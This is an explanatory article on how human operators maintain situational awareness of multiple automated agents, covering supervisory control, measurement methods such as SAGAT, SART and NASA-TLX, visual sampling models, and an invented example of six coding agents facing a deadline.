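# Human situational awareness of multi-agent systems: time pressure, stakes and the design of monitoring displays

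## What an operator of many agents needs to know

Situational awareness is a person's perception of what is going on, understanding of what it means, and expectation of what comes next. Researchers developed the idea largely around pilots and soldiers, who have to act while their surroundings keep changing. An operator, the person who supervises a group of automated agents, faces much the same problem. An agent is any machine or program that pursues a task with some autonomy, such as a drone, a robot, or software in which a language model chooses each next step. The operator can rarely watch the agents directly, so most of what the operator knows comes from a runtime display, a screen that reports what the agents are doing while they work. An operator who misreads that screen, or seldom looks at it, may step in too late or leave a failing system alone.

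### Supervisory control

An operator of many agents sets goals, watches the automation and intervenes now and then, rather than steering any agent continuously. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes five roles for the operator, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The operator plans the course of action, instructs the automation, monitors its work, intervenes when it needs correcting, and learns from the outcome to improve later plans. This cycle may repeat several times within one task.

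Chen and colleagues point out that the need to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. For example, an operator who tells two coding agents at the start which files each may edit has one less thing to watch for later.

The level of automation also matters, because it determines when the operator learns of an action. The same review reproduces a ten-level scale from earlier work by Parasuraman and co-authors. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first, then informs the operator as necessary (level 7), only if asked (level 8), or only if it "decides" to (level 9). At level 10 it ignores the operator. Above level 6, the operator may therefore not learn of an action before it happens, and awareness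 depends on what the display reports afterwards and whether the operator looks. A coding agent that works for an hour without asking anything would be at about level 7 or 8, dropping to level 5 whenever it stops to request permission.

Chen and colleagues warn that at the top of the scale, monitoring becomes a vigilance task, a long watch for rare events. This can lead to complacency, in which the operator checks the automation less often than its failures warrant. They write about military vehicles, but this part of their argument doesn't depend on the agents being vehicles.

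Monitoring and intervention are also becoming legal duties in some settings. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. It also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is using automated advice in place of one's own search for information. Under a 2026 amendment, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

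### Three levels of awareness

The most common definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who published it in 1988 and built her 1995 theory on it. A person with good awareness perceives the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehends their meaning, and projects their status into the near future. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a study of helmet-mounted displays for infantry, describes these three levels in more detail. Perception is noticing and attending to information. Comprehension is combining several pieces of information and judging how they bear on a goal. Projection is forecasting how the situation will develop, early enough to act on the forecast.

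Each level builds on the one before, and a person can reach one without reaching the next. An operator may read every line of a display correctly but not realize that two of the lines together indicate a problem. Another may see the problem but misjudge how long there is to deal with it.

In Endsley's account, the main limits on situational awareness are attention and working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about. Experience eases both limits. Someone who knows a system well has a mental model of its parts and how they behave, so they know where to look and what to expect without much effort. For example, an operator who has watched the same agents for months can recognize a normal silence that a new operator would have to reason about.

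The National Research Council also says that attention can start from a goal or from a cue. A person with a goal looks for the information it requires, while a conspicuous cue, such as a warning light that interrupts a routine, can give the person a new goal. Good awareness depends on switching between the two, and a person deep in a search can miss cues that would otherwise be obvious.

Attending to one part of a situation also takes attention away from the rest. The Council separates a soldier's local awareness (the immediate surroundings) from global awareness (where other units are and where they are heading), and cautions that a display can improve global awareness while damaging local awareness. For an operator of software agents, the equivalent of the immediate surroundings is probably a single agent's trace, the step-by-step record of its actions and stated reasons. An operator who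 spends ten minutes reading one trace can come to understand that agent very well but be ten minutes out of date on all the others.

### Three layers of system state

Endsley's levels describe the operator's awareness but don't specify what the operator has to be aware of. For a group of agents, it helps to separate three layers of system state: the status of each agent, the relations between agents, and progress towards the goal.

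Displays cover the status layer most readily. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed specification for how agents report their state, includes an illustrative dashboard for a person who supervises twelve agents. Each row shows an agent's lifecycle state, health, task and the age of its last heartbeat, a periodic signal that the agent is still there. The agents that most need attention come first. An unreachable agent is at the top, with a mark beside its last known task to show that the information is stale.

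That mark matters because a status word is only a report from some part of the software at some moment. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes a system for managing the tasks of deployed agents, lists values such as pending, claimed, blocked, completed and failed. It also notes that the system's interface may still show "running" after the underlying program has reported a task complete, because the service is waiting for the result. The evaluation keeps the source of each status on record and requires claims of completion to agree with independent business evidence. An operator who wants to rely on a status word similarly needs to know which component produced it and how long ago.

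Relations between agents include dependencies (one agent needs another's output), messages, and conflicts over shared resources. The ASP dashboard covers a little of this layer with a side panel that shows which agent holds the floor in a shared conversation and which are queueing for it. The illustration has no panel for dependencies between tasks or progress towards a goal.

An engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a problem with agents that were writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, the project involved sixteen agents, about 2,000 sessions over two weeks, and roughly 100,000 lines of code. While many separate tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each picking a different test. Then they began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of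 an operating system, which is one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. A display with one status word per agent could have correctly shown sixteen agents running while the project made no progress. The project got past the problem, and the compiler later built Linux for three processor families.

The slides also describe smaller versions of the same difficulty. Two tasks may each settle the same open question about how to organise the data. One task may need an output that another agent has not yet designed. Several agents may edit one function with no rule about who owns it. These problems can arise even when every agent is working properly, so the status layer may show nothing unusual. Vehicles can get in each other's way too, but coding agents share text that any of them can rewrite in seconds, so the layer that covers interactions between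 agents is probably more important for them.

Of the three layers, the operator ultimately cares about progress towards the goal, and the other two cannot substitute for it. All the agents may be healthy and free of conflicts while working on the wrong thing. An agent may also fail without affecting the result, because another has already done its task.

### Six agents and a deadline

An invented example shows how the levels and layers fit together. An online shop is moving to a new payment provider, and a developer has six language-model agents working on the change. They started at 13:00, and the new version has to go live at 17:00. Before that, it must pass 40 tests. The developer is also answering messages and reviewing a colleague's code, and so looks at the agents only from time to time. (Six is a convenient number here; how many agents one person can supervise at once is a separate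 question.)

The status display has one row per agent, showing its name, task, a status word and the time since its last report. A clock counts down to the deadline. For anything else, the operator has to open the agents' traces or the test log. At 15:00 all six rows read "running", and every agent has reported within the past minute.

| Agent | Task | Display at 15:00 | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
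| A | Design a new format for stored orders | Running | Finished at 14:50; the service is waiting for the result file |
| B | Write the payment code | Running | Keeps rewriting the function that adds up an order, and undoes C's changes |
| C | Write the checkout page | Running | Keeps rewriting the same function, and undoes B's changes |
| D | Move existing orders to the new format | Running | Looks for A's result file once a minute and does nothing else |
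| E | Run the 40 tests after every change and send failures to B and C | Running | Works correctly; 24 tests pass, the same number as at 14:20 |
| F | Write help pages for customers | Running | Works correctly; none of the tests depend on it |

From a glance at the display, the operator perceives only the status layer. To perceive the relations, the operator has to find out that B and C have been changing the same function in turn and that D needs a file from A. To perceive progress, the operator needs two numbers from the test log, 24 passes at 14:20 and 24 at 15:00, because the current count alone would look respectable for the halfway point.

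Comprehension means understanding what these facts mean together. The many edits by B and C are a sign of conflict, although they would look like progress in a list of recent activity. E is working as intended, but each failure it reports sets off another round of edits. In the table, "running" can mean that an agent has finished (A), is waiting (D) or is working (the other four). If 12 of the 16 failing tests involve the disputed function and 4 involve the old orders, the conflict is the larger obstacle and deserves attention first, but the release also cannot go ahead until the file arrives.

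The operator also needs to predict what will happen next. Between 13:00 and 14:20 the number of passing tests rose from 0 to 24, a rate of 18 an hour. At that rate the remaining 16 would take about 53 minutes, so the release can still be on time if the operator removes both obstacles by shortly after 16:00 and the remaining tests are no harder than the earlier ones. If the operator does nothing, B and C will probably go on as before, and at 17:00 the display may well show six agents running and a missed deadline. The operator should also anticipate the effects of the remedy. Giving B sole charge of the function would end the conflict, but C might then have to rewrite part of the checkout page.

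### Workload

Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. Researchers usually ask operators to rate their own workload, and they measure awareness separately because neither measure can replace the other.

According to the National Research Council, awareness can be independent of workload as long as the workload is low to moderate. People working equally hard may understand the situation well or misinterpret it, and a well-designed system may give good awareness for little effort. At very high workload, awareness may suffer because the person has too much information and too many tasks, and attends to only some of them.

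The Council describes how an operator with little to do can also have little idea of what is going on and not be trying to find out, because of inattention, low motivation or the difficulty of staying vigilant. The developer at 15:00 could easily be in this position. Six rows are marked "running", nothing on the screen calls for action, and a workload rating at that moment would be close to the bottom of the scale.

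Automation makes this state more likely, and the Council gives three possible reasons. People who monitor may lose vigilance and become complacent. They receive information passively, whereas someone who does the task by hand has to process it actively. Automation can also remove or change the feedback that people got from the work itself. A programmer who writes the payment code personally notices within minutes that somebody else keeps changing it back, but one who supervises agents B and C finds out only if the display shows it. When something fails, an operator who has lost track may be slower to notice the problem and then needs extra time to get reoriented before diagnosing it.

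How much the developer finds out at 15:00 also depends on time pressure, interface complexity and stakes. Time pressure is a shortage of time for the decision at hand. The test log takes as long to read at 16:00 as at 15:00, but by 16:00 spending those few minutes may make the release late. Interface complexity is how much the display shows and how it is arranged. A panel for dependencies and a graph of passing tests would have revealed the conflict, but they would also have given the operator more to read on every visit, and the Council cautions that new information always places some burden on the person who must process it. Stakes are the consequences that the operator expects from a wrong decision. A developer who believes that a faulty total would overcharge thousands of customers has more reason to open the log than one who thinks the release is a trial run, but may still not open it.

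## How situational awareness and workload are measured

A researcher watching the developer at 15:00 would see a glance at six rows marked "running" and then a return to answering messages. The glance would look much the same whether or not the developer understood the situation. To find out whether operators understand, researchers ask them questions about the situation, have them rate themselves, or record which parts of a display they look at or open.

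### Questions during a freeze

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what an operator knows partway through a simulated task. The researcher first does a goal-directed task analysis, which lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves, and the information each decision requires. These information requirements become the questions. During the task, the researcher pauses the simulation, blanks the screen and has the operator answer from memory, then resumes the simulation where it stopped. An answer is correct if it matches the state of the simulation at the pause. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, overall and for each level of awareness.

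If a researcher turned the six-agent example into a simulation and froze it at 15:00, the questions might include these:

- Perception: How many of the 40 tests pass at the moment? (24)
- Comprehension: Which agents are undoing each other's work? (B and C)
- Projection: If nobody intervenes, will all 40 tests pass by 17:00? (No)

A developer who had just read the test log but never compared the agents' edits might answer "24", "I don't know" and "yes", for a score of 33%. The breakdown is more useful than the total here because it suggests the developer can find single facts on the display but has trouble combining them.

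The projection question is the hardest to score because its answer depends on what happens next. The researcher can run a copy of the simulation forward without the operator, but language-model agents may behave differently each time from the same starting point, so establishing that "no" is the right answer would probably take several copies. Questions about robots often cover only the next few seconds, which avoids most of this difficulty.

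Freezes should come at unpredictable times, because an operator who expects one can memorize the screen just before it. The wording of the questions also matters, because a question can reveal information. The developer learns from the comprehension question above that there is a conflict, and may go looking for it as soon as the task resumes.

### Questions with the display in view

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the display visible and the task running while the operator answers questions. The operator may look up the answers, and the researcher measures how long a correct answer takes. The method is based on the idea that awareness includes knowing where to find information. A developer who remembers the number of passing tests might give it in two seconds, one who knows it is in the test log might need ten, and one who has to search the agents' traces might need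 a minute. Tests in which people answer questions about an agent's trace while looking at it are similar.

In the usual SPAM procedure, the operator first accepts a prompt, and timing of the answer starts only then. The delay before accepting gives a rough indication of workload. However, busy operators can put off questions until their workload drops, so the researcher may collect few answers from the moments that matter most. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found that SPAM interfered with the operator's work in 40% of the studies she examined. She also reports that some operators trade accuracy for speed, and that response times depend on workload as well as awareness.

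### Self-ratings

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which Taylor published in 1990, is a questionnaire that operators usually fill in after the task. They rate ten items from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Three items concern the demand on their attention (how unstable, complex and variable the situation was). Four concern the supply of attention (arousal, concentration, division of attention and spare capacity), and three concern understanding (the quantity and quality of the information, and familiarity with the situation). The score is

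SART = understanding − (demand − supply),

where each term is the sum of its items. It can range from −14 to 46.

The formula can give a lower score to someone who knows more, because it counts a calm situation and spare capacity as awareness. Suppose that at 15:00 the developer's ratings add up to 16 for understanding, 7 for demand and 18 for supply. The score is 16 − (7 − 18) = 27. The developer then opens two traces and discovers the conflict between B and C. The situation now seems less stable and more complex, so demand rises to 13, and supply falls to 15 because the developer has less capacity to spare. Understanding stays at 16 because the developer already felt well informed. The new score is 16 − (13 − 15) = 18, a third lower than before, although the developer now knows more.

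### Workload ratings

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Operators rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and their own performance, which runs from perfect (0) to failure (100). In the original version, they also compare the items in all 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick an item becomes its weight in the overall score. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average of the six ratings.

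For example, the developer might rate mental demand 20, physical demand 5, time pressure 30, effort 15, frustration 5 and performance 15. The plain average is 15. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 2, 1 and 3 in the same order, the weighted score is 300 / 15 = 20. Both scores are low, partly because the developer believes the work is going well.

Researchers can also measure workload with a secondary task, such as responding to a light. Slower responses suggest that the main task has left the operator with less capacity. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, used both kinds of measure in a study of people operating unmanned vehicles on a space station inspection task. Awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased. However, awareness didn't correlate with either measure of workload for 30% of the participants, and it correlated with only one for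 another 50%. Designers therefore can't rely on a drop in NASA-TLX scores to show that a new display improves awareness.

### Eye tracking and logs

An eye tracker uses cameras to follow the operator's gaze. It records fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Researchers can use these to work out which items the operator looked at, in what order and for how long. The method doesn't interrupt the task or hint to the operator which items are important.

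Looking at an item does not prove that the operator understood it. The developer could look at A's row for three seconds, read "running" correctly, and still not realize that A finished ten minutes ago. A long fixation is also ambiguous, because people may linger on something that interests or confuses them. In *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed how physiological measures relate to SAGAT, SPAM and SART, and wrote that it was unclear at the outset which physiological measures could predict awareness.

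Logs of display use show which panels the operator opened and when. They are easy to collect and suit a developer who works at an ordinary desk for hours. But they only record what the operator has to open. The six status rows are always on the screen, so reading them leaves no entry, while a test log left open behind another window may count as 40 minutes of use. Some experiments address this by covering each item until the operator moves the mouse over it.

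Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, used eye tracking to time how quickly pilots found a drone when prompted. Five professional military helicopter pilots, with an average of 2,265 flight hours, sat in a simulator and assigned 44 tasks to drones on a touchscreen map as the number of drones rose gradually from one to seven. Eight times, the pilot read an instruction on a side screen to look at a particular drone. The researchers measured the time from when the pilot's gaze left that screen to when it settled on the drone. A pilot who already knew where the drone was should look straight at it instead of having to search.

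| Drones | Timed responses | Median time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Shillig and his co-authors conclude that awareness declined with more than two drones, far fewer than the five to seven they had expected pilots to manage. The data give this little support. No two conditions differed significantly (the lowest p-value was 0.17), and the median for four drones was close to that for two. They also cite growing variation as a sign of decline, but the standard deviation was almost as high with two drones as with seven. They attribute the slowest responses with two drones to a lack of training, which is plausible but means that practice and the number of drones changed together.

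The pilots' gaze paths are more informative than their search times. When pilots knew where a drone was, they looked near it almost at once. When they confused two drones, they tended to look first at the wrong one, often the one they had dealt with most recently. In one case the pilot looked in three wrong places before finding the drone, all within half a second. That is about the median time for two drones, so the total time alone would not have shown the search. The test covers only location, so a pilot could find all seven drones immediately and still not know that two of them were about to attack the same target.

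### SAGAT and SART side by side

Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) gave SAGAT and SART to the same 31 people in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*. Each participant helped a simulated swarm of 20 robots search for a target. The robots could find the target by themselves but had no information about certain hazards that disabled them. Participants received messages about the hazards, used a tablet to mark areas to avoid, and swiped to push nearby robots in a chosen direction.

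Each task lasted five minutes, during which the researchers hid the screen twice and asked 14 questions each time, with an "I don't know" option to discourage guessing. Participants filled in SART afterwards. Everyone did three tasks, with hazards that appeared at random, moved or spread, and then repeated all three in a different order. The main performance measure was the distance between the target and the centre of the robots that were still active, so lower was better.

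On the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores got the robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). Perception (−0.64) and projection (−0.60) scores correlated more strongly with distance than comprehension scores did (−0.32). SART scores did not correlate significantly with distance.

The figure of −0.61 is probably too strong, because Wattearachchi and colleagues focused on the second attempt partly for its larger number of significant correlations. Even before allowing for that choice, the true value could lie anywhere from roughly −0.3 to −0.8 with 31 people. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since good performance may have made the questions easier. Many questions were about the positions of the robots and the target, and a cluster of robots around the target is easier to remember than 20 scattered ones.

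Performance also changed a lot between attempts, but neither overall awareness score (SAGAT or SART) changed significantly. The median distance fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres with random hazards and rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres with moving ones.

The participants dealt with the robots as one group and had no separate tasks or dependencies to follow, so the results may apply better to awareness of overall progress than to awareness of what each agent is doing.

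### Disputes over validity

One objection to SAGAT is that blanking the screen makes it a test of memory rather than awareness. Operators normally have little reason to memorize a number they can look at again. Endsley concluded from a meta-analysis of 243 studies that SAGAT does not rely too heavily on memory or disrupt performance. She developed the technique, so independent confirmation would carry more weight.

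For operators of software agents, the best measure probably depends on the task being studied. The developer spends most of the afternoon away from the display and decides from memory whether to go back to it, so a memory test is reasonable for studying that decision. SPAM is closer to the diagnosis that follows, which the developer does with the traces and the test log open.

Self-ratings have weaker support. In Endsley's meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (2020), some studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. She thinks this is because self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload.

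In the swarm study, Wattearachchi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT and SART and interpret it as agreement. But a high score means good awareness on both measures, so a negative correlation would mean that people who knew more tended to rate themselves lower. Either the minus sign is a misprint or the interpretation is wrong, which makes the study hard to use as evidence for or against agreement between the measures. Self-ratings may still be worth collecting as a measure of confidence, since an operator who feels well informed has less reason to check.

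Researchers disagree most sharply about how strongly awareness predicts performance. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis gave average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that these averages included only results that were statistically significant or nearly so. When they included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell to 0.29, compared with 0.46 for the filtered results across all measures.

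The filter inflates the average because the samples were small. The median study had 24 participants, and at that size a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 to pass even the looser of Endsley's two thresholds. The average of the results that pass must therefore be higher than 0.27, whatever the true value is. Endsley also gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant, so a paper could improve its score by reporting more tests. Bakdash and colleagues calculate that if the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of a significant result from one test but a 79% chance of at least one from three.

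The same problem affects Endsley's figures for sensitivity, or how often a measure detects a difference between conditions, such as two displays. She reports 94% for SAGAT, 73% for questions that experimenters ask aloud or on screen during the task, and 64% for SPAM. Bakdash and colleagues say these figures also rest on an "at least one" rule. SAGAT may still be the most sensitive of the three, but the percentages don't reliably show how often it would detect a real difference.

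Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) followed the critique with a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A more recent meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate and positive.

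The evidence favours a real but modest link between situational awareness and performance, and its strength varies greatly between tasks. One explanation is that operators can understand a problem but be unable to fix it, and agents can succeed without anyone watching them. A designer who shows that a new display raises SAGAT scores still has to test whether operators intervene sooner or get better results with it.

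Much of this research involves pilots, drivers and medical staff, who usually attend to one vehicle or patient at a time. Military command and control is arguably closer to supervising many agents than flying a single aircraft is. In *Situation awareness measurement*, an older review of measures for command and control, Salmon wrote that no valid and reliable technique had yet emerged for that setting.

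### Detecting whether the operator looked

Sometimes the question is simply whether the operator consulted the display at all. In the six-agent example, a researcher might want to know whether the developer opened the test log before 15:00. The measures differ considerably in how well they can show this.

| Measure | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| SAGAT | A correct answer of 24 suggests a recent look, but could be a guess or come from a colleague. A wrong answer could mean that the developer looked and forgot. |
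| SPAM | A quick answer without opening the log suggests an earlier look. Otherwise, the question itself sends the developer to the log. |
| SART | Nothing direct. A developer who never looked may feel well informed. |
| NASA-TLX | Nothing direct. A low score is compatible with efficient reading and with not reading. |
| Eye tracking | Whether and when the developer's gaze rested on the log, but not whether the developer understood it. |
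| Logs of display use | Whether and when the developer opened the log, but not whether the developer read it. |

Researchers can better tell whether someone read part of a display by combining a record of its use with a question about a fact shown only there. For example, the number of passing tests shown in a log could drop from 24 to 19 two minutes before the simulation freezes for questions. A developer who opened the log in those two minutes and answers "19" almost certainly read it. One who opened it and answers "24" probably didn't take in the change, and one who answers "24" without opening it is relying on old information.

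## How operators decide when to look at a display

The developer in the six-agent example has to keep deciding whether to leave other work and look at the agents. Some researchers study decisions like this by tracking people's eye movements while several instruments change at once. Others give people automated advice that is nearly always right and record how thoroughly they check it.

### Sampling a changing signal

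In the 1960s John Senders, a human factors researcher, applied the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem from signal processing to people who watch instruments. According to the theorem, reconstructing a signal requires at least 2W samples a second, where W is the signal's bandwidth (roughly the highest frequency at which it varies, in hertz). Senders argued that to keep track of an instrument, a person must likewise look at it at least 2W times a second.

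Suppose an operator supervises eight agents, and the state of each varies with a bandwidth of 0.02 hertz, or one full cycle every 50 seconds. Each agent then needs 0.04 looks a second, which is one look every 25 seconds. If a look takes 3 seconds, the share of the operator's time that goes on looking is

8 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.96, or 96%.

Checking all eight agents takes 24 of every 25 seconds, which leaves one second for anything else, including fixing a problem. If one look takes 10 seconds, the round lasts 31 seconds and every agent is overdue for a check. A ninth agent would require 108% of the operator's time, which is one reason a person can follow only a limited number of agents.

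This arithmetic assumes that people attend to one thing at a time. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, defended that assumption and proposed using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how often two instruments would need attention at once. They said they had not yet tested some of these ideas.

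The 2W rule predicted glance rates well in Senders's first experiment, which *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes in detail. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They glanced at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second. In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials, and their glance rate rose much less steeply with W, at 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest dial (0.03 hertz) about three times as often as the rule requires and at the fastest (0.48 hertz) about half as often as it requires.

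The bandwidths add up to 1.2 hertz in both set-ups, so the later group did not have more change to follow overall. Senders suspected that people forgot the readings of the slow dials and looked again to refresh their memory. Another possible explanation is that people could see how fast a pointer was moving as well as where it was. In theory, an observer who gets both from each look needs only W looks a second, instead of 2W, to follow a dial with a bandwidth of W hertz. A display that shows a trend next to each number might likewise reduce how often an operator needs to look.

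The sampling theorem applies to signals that vary smoothly, such as a dial's reading, but a software agent's status can jump from "running" to "failed" a second after the operator looks away. Agents can also keep logs, whereas a dial reading that nobody sees is lost. A developer who opens a test log at 15:00 can still find the count from 14:20, so infrequent checks delay the operator's response but need not lose the information.

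### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Bandwidth does not measure an instrument's importance. In an early study, Fitts and co-workers recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing and treated the number of fixations on an instrument as a measure of its importance. The human factors researcher Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments with the fastest pointers. Fitts had not recorded the pointers' movements, so nobody could test this explanation.

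Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined both ideas in the SEEV model, which estimates how likely a person is to look at a given area. Its name comes from its four terms:

- Salience: how much the area stands out from its background.
- Effort: how far the eyes or head must move to look at it.
- Expectancy: how often the person expects something there to change, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth.
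- Value: how important it is to notice events there, or what it costs to miss them.

Effort makes a look less likely, and the other three factors make it more likely. On the developer's screen, the countdown clock changes every second and takes no effort to read. The test log is far more valuable, but the developer has to open it and nothing draws attention to it. The model would therefore predict many glances at the clock and few at the log, even though the clock contains no information about the agents.

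Eisma and his co-authors tested three of the four terms with an eye tracker. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials with the bandwidths Senders had used, and asked them to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold. The glance rates closely resembled those Senders had found. A later article, *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, also concludes that his findings replicate.

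However, the students' chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed at that moment, so they didn't look at regular intervals. This is known as conditional sampling. Senders had proposed models of this kind but could not test them because the equipment of the time could not record eye and pointer movements in sync. Effort also mattered, as the students came closer to the 2W rule when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than at its outer edges.

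Expectancy and salience are hard to separate in these experiments. A fast pointer gives people a reason to expect change, but its movement can also attract attention in peripheral vision. Another replication, *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), concluded that bandwidth and salience both drive attention, and recommended making the critical parts of a display salient. A list of identical status words fails to do this, because the row for a stuck agent looks like all the others.

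The experiments with dials offer less evidence on value. Eisma and colleagues, like Senders, treated all six dials as equally important. They cite three experiments by Fleetwood, each with only five participants, in which some dials earned more points than others and participants changed the time they spent on each dial accordingly. Eisma and colleagues report that the SEEV model has wider support, but people who do nothing but watch dials for 90 seconds are in a very different position from a developer who has to leave other work to look.

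### When a look is worth its cost

SEEV describes where people tend to look, whereas an early model by Carbonell addressed where they should look. In his model, every look at one instrument postpones a look at the others. The risk of leaving an instrument unobserved is the probability that it will cross its threshold multiplied by the severity of the consequences if it does. This probability grows with time since the last look. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk.

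A simpler version for a single look is to look when

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that there is a fault, q is the chance that the look reveals it, L is the loss that the operator avoids by finding it now, and c is the cost of looking. The following numbers are only an illustration, not measurements. Suppose an agent has gone ten minutes without a look, and there is a 2% chance that it has gone wrong. A look at its trace has a 70% chance of revealing the fault and would save 1,800 seconds (half an hour) of rework. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,800 = 25.2 seconds. That exceeds the cost of a 20-second look, so the developer should look.

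| Case | Expected saving (s) | Cost of looking (s) | Look after ten minutes? | When a look starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 25.2 | 20 | Yes | About 8 minutes |
| Cost doubled | 25.2 | 40 | No | About 16 minutes |
| Cost doubled, loss ten times as large | 252 | 40 | Yes | About 1.6 minutes |

The last column assumes that the chance of a fault starts at zero after each look and rises by 0.2 percentage points a minute, while the other values stay the same. Under these assumptions, the rule also determines how often to look. Doubling the cost of a look doubles the wait before the next one is worthwhile, and making the loss ten times larger cuts the wait to a tenth.

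Time pressure should usually reduce checking because it makes each second of looking harder to spare. But it could also increase the loss, L, if finding a fault later would leave no time to repair it. The prediction for experiments with deadlines therefore depends on which effect is larger. A more complex display takes longer to read, which raises c, and may hide the fault among other items, which lowers q. Both changes discourage looking. But if the extra items reveal a fault that a simpler display wouldn't show, q rises and the complex display may be worth the extra time. Higher stakes raise L, so they should increase checking. Experiments on perceived risk can test this prediction.

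With the starting values, a look saves the developer a net of only about 5 seconds on average. If the chance of a fault were 1.5% instead of 2%, the look would take slightly more time than it saved. Few operators could learn from experience which of those two rates they faced, so some will check too much or too little even if they try to follow the rule.

### Checks that rarely pay off

In the same example, only 1.4% of looks find a fault (0.02 × 0.7), so a developer who follows the rule has about an even chance of looking 50 times in a row without finding anything. Each look takes 20 seconds, and the developer could easily conclude from experience alone that looking is a waste of time.

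Roth, Wänke and Erev's *Click Or Skip* studied how people learn from checks like these. In the first of four experiments, 48 participants, mostly students, chose between "Check" and "Continue" 100 times. They did not know the payoffs in advance, but after each choice they saw what both options would have earned. Continuing earned 2 points 90% of the time and lost 11 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. Checking earned 1 point 90% of the time and lost 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Checking was better on average but worse in nine rounds out of ten.

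On the first round, 71% of participants checked. By the third round only 23% did, and the average over all 100 rounds was 41%. The second experiment reversed the pattern of payoffs: checking gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 otherwise. Participants checked in 64% of rounds, although they would have done better on average by never checking.

The researchers explain both results by supposing that people rely on a handful of past rounds, in which rare events often don't appear. If someone recalls five rounds and the large loss occurs in one round out of ten, there is a 59% chance that none of the five includes it. In that case, they would see only that checking lost them a point each time. A model based on samples of one to nine rounds predicted a checking rate of 34% in the first experiment, fairly close to the actual 41%.

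The fourth experiment compared two ways to encourage checking. Forty people could take a gamble, decline it, or pay to check which choice was better. Checking had the highest average payoff, but in any single round either taking or declining the gamble would have paid more. People checked 17.7% of the time. Cutting the cost of a check to a fifth of its original level raised this to 27.3%, while adding a small bonus for every check raised it to 60%. Checking had the same average payoff after either change, but with the bonus it was also the best choice in 75% of rounds.

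The first experiment gave people little reason to get the answer right, since the two options differed by an average of 0.1 points and a point was worth about half a US cent. The fourth experiment is more convincing because people still rarely checked even though the gap was larger (0.5 points for checking against 0.1 for the gamble, before the cost reduction or bonus).

Operators usually get less feedback than these participants did. A developer who doesn't open the log may never learn what it would have shown. But checking feels similar in the short term, and Roth and colleagues' results suggest that making a log quicker to open may not be enough. It may help more if the log shows something useful every time, even when nothing is wrong, such as an updated estimate of when the tests will all pass.

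### Complacency and the effect of one failure

Operators may also check a display less often because they come to trust the automation. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and most forms of automation bias arise when automation changes how people use their attention. An operator may watch the automated process less closely or turn to something else. How much this happens depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

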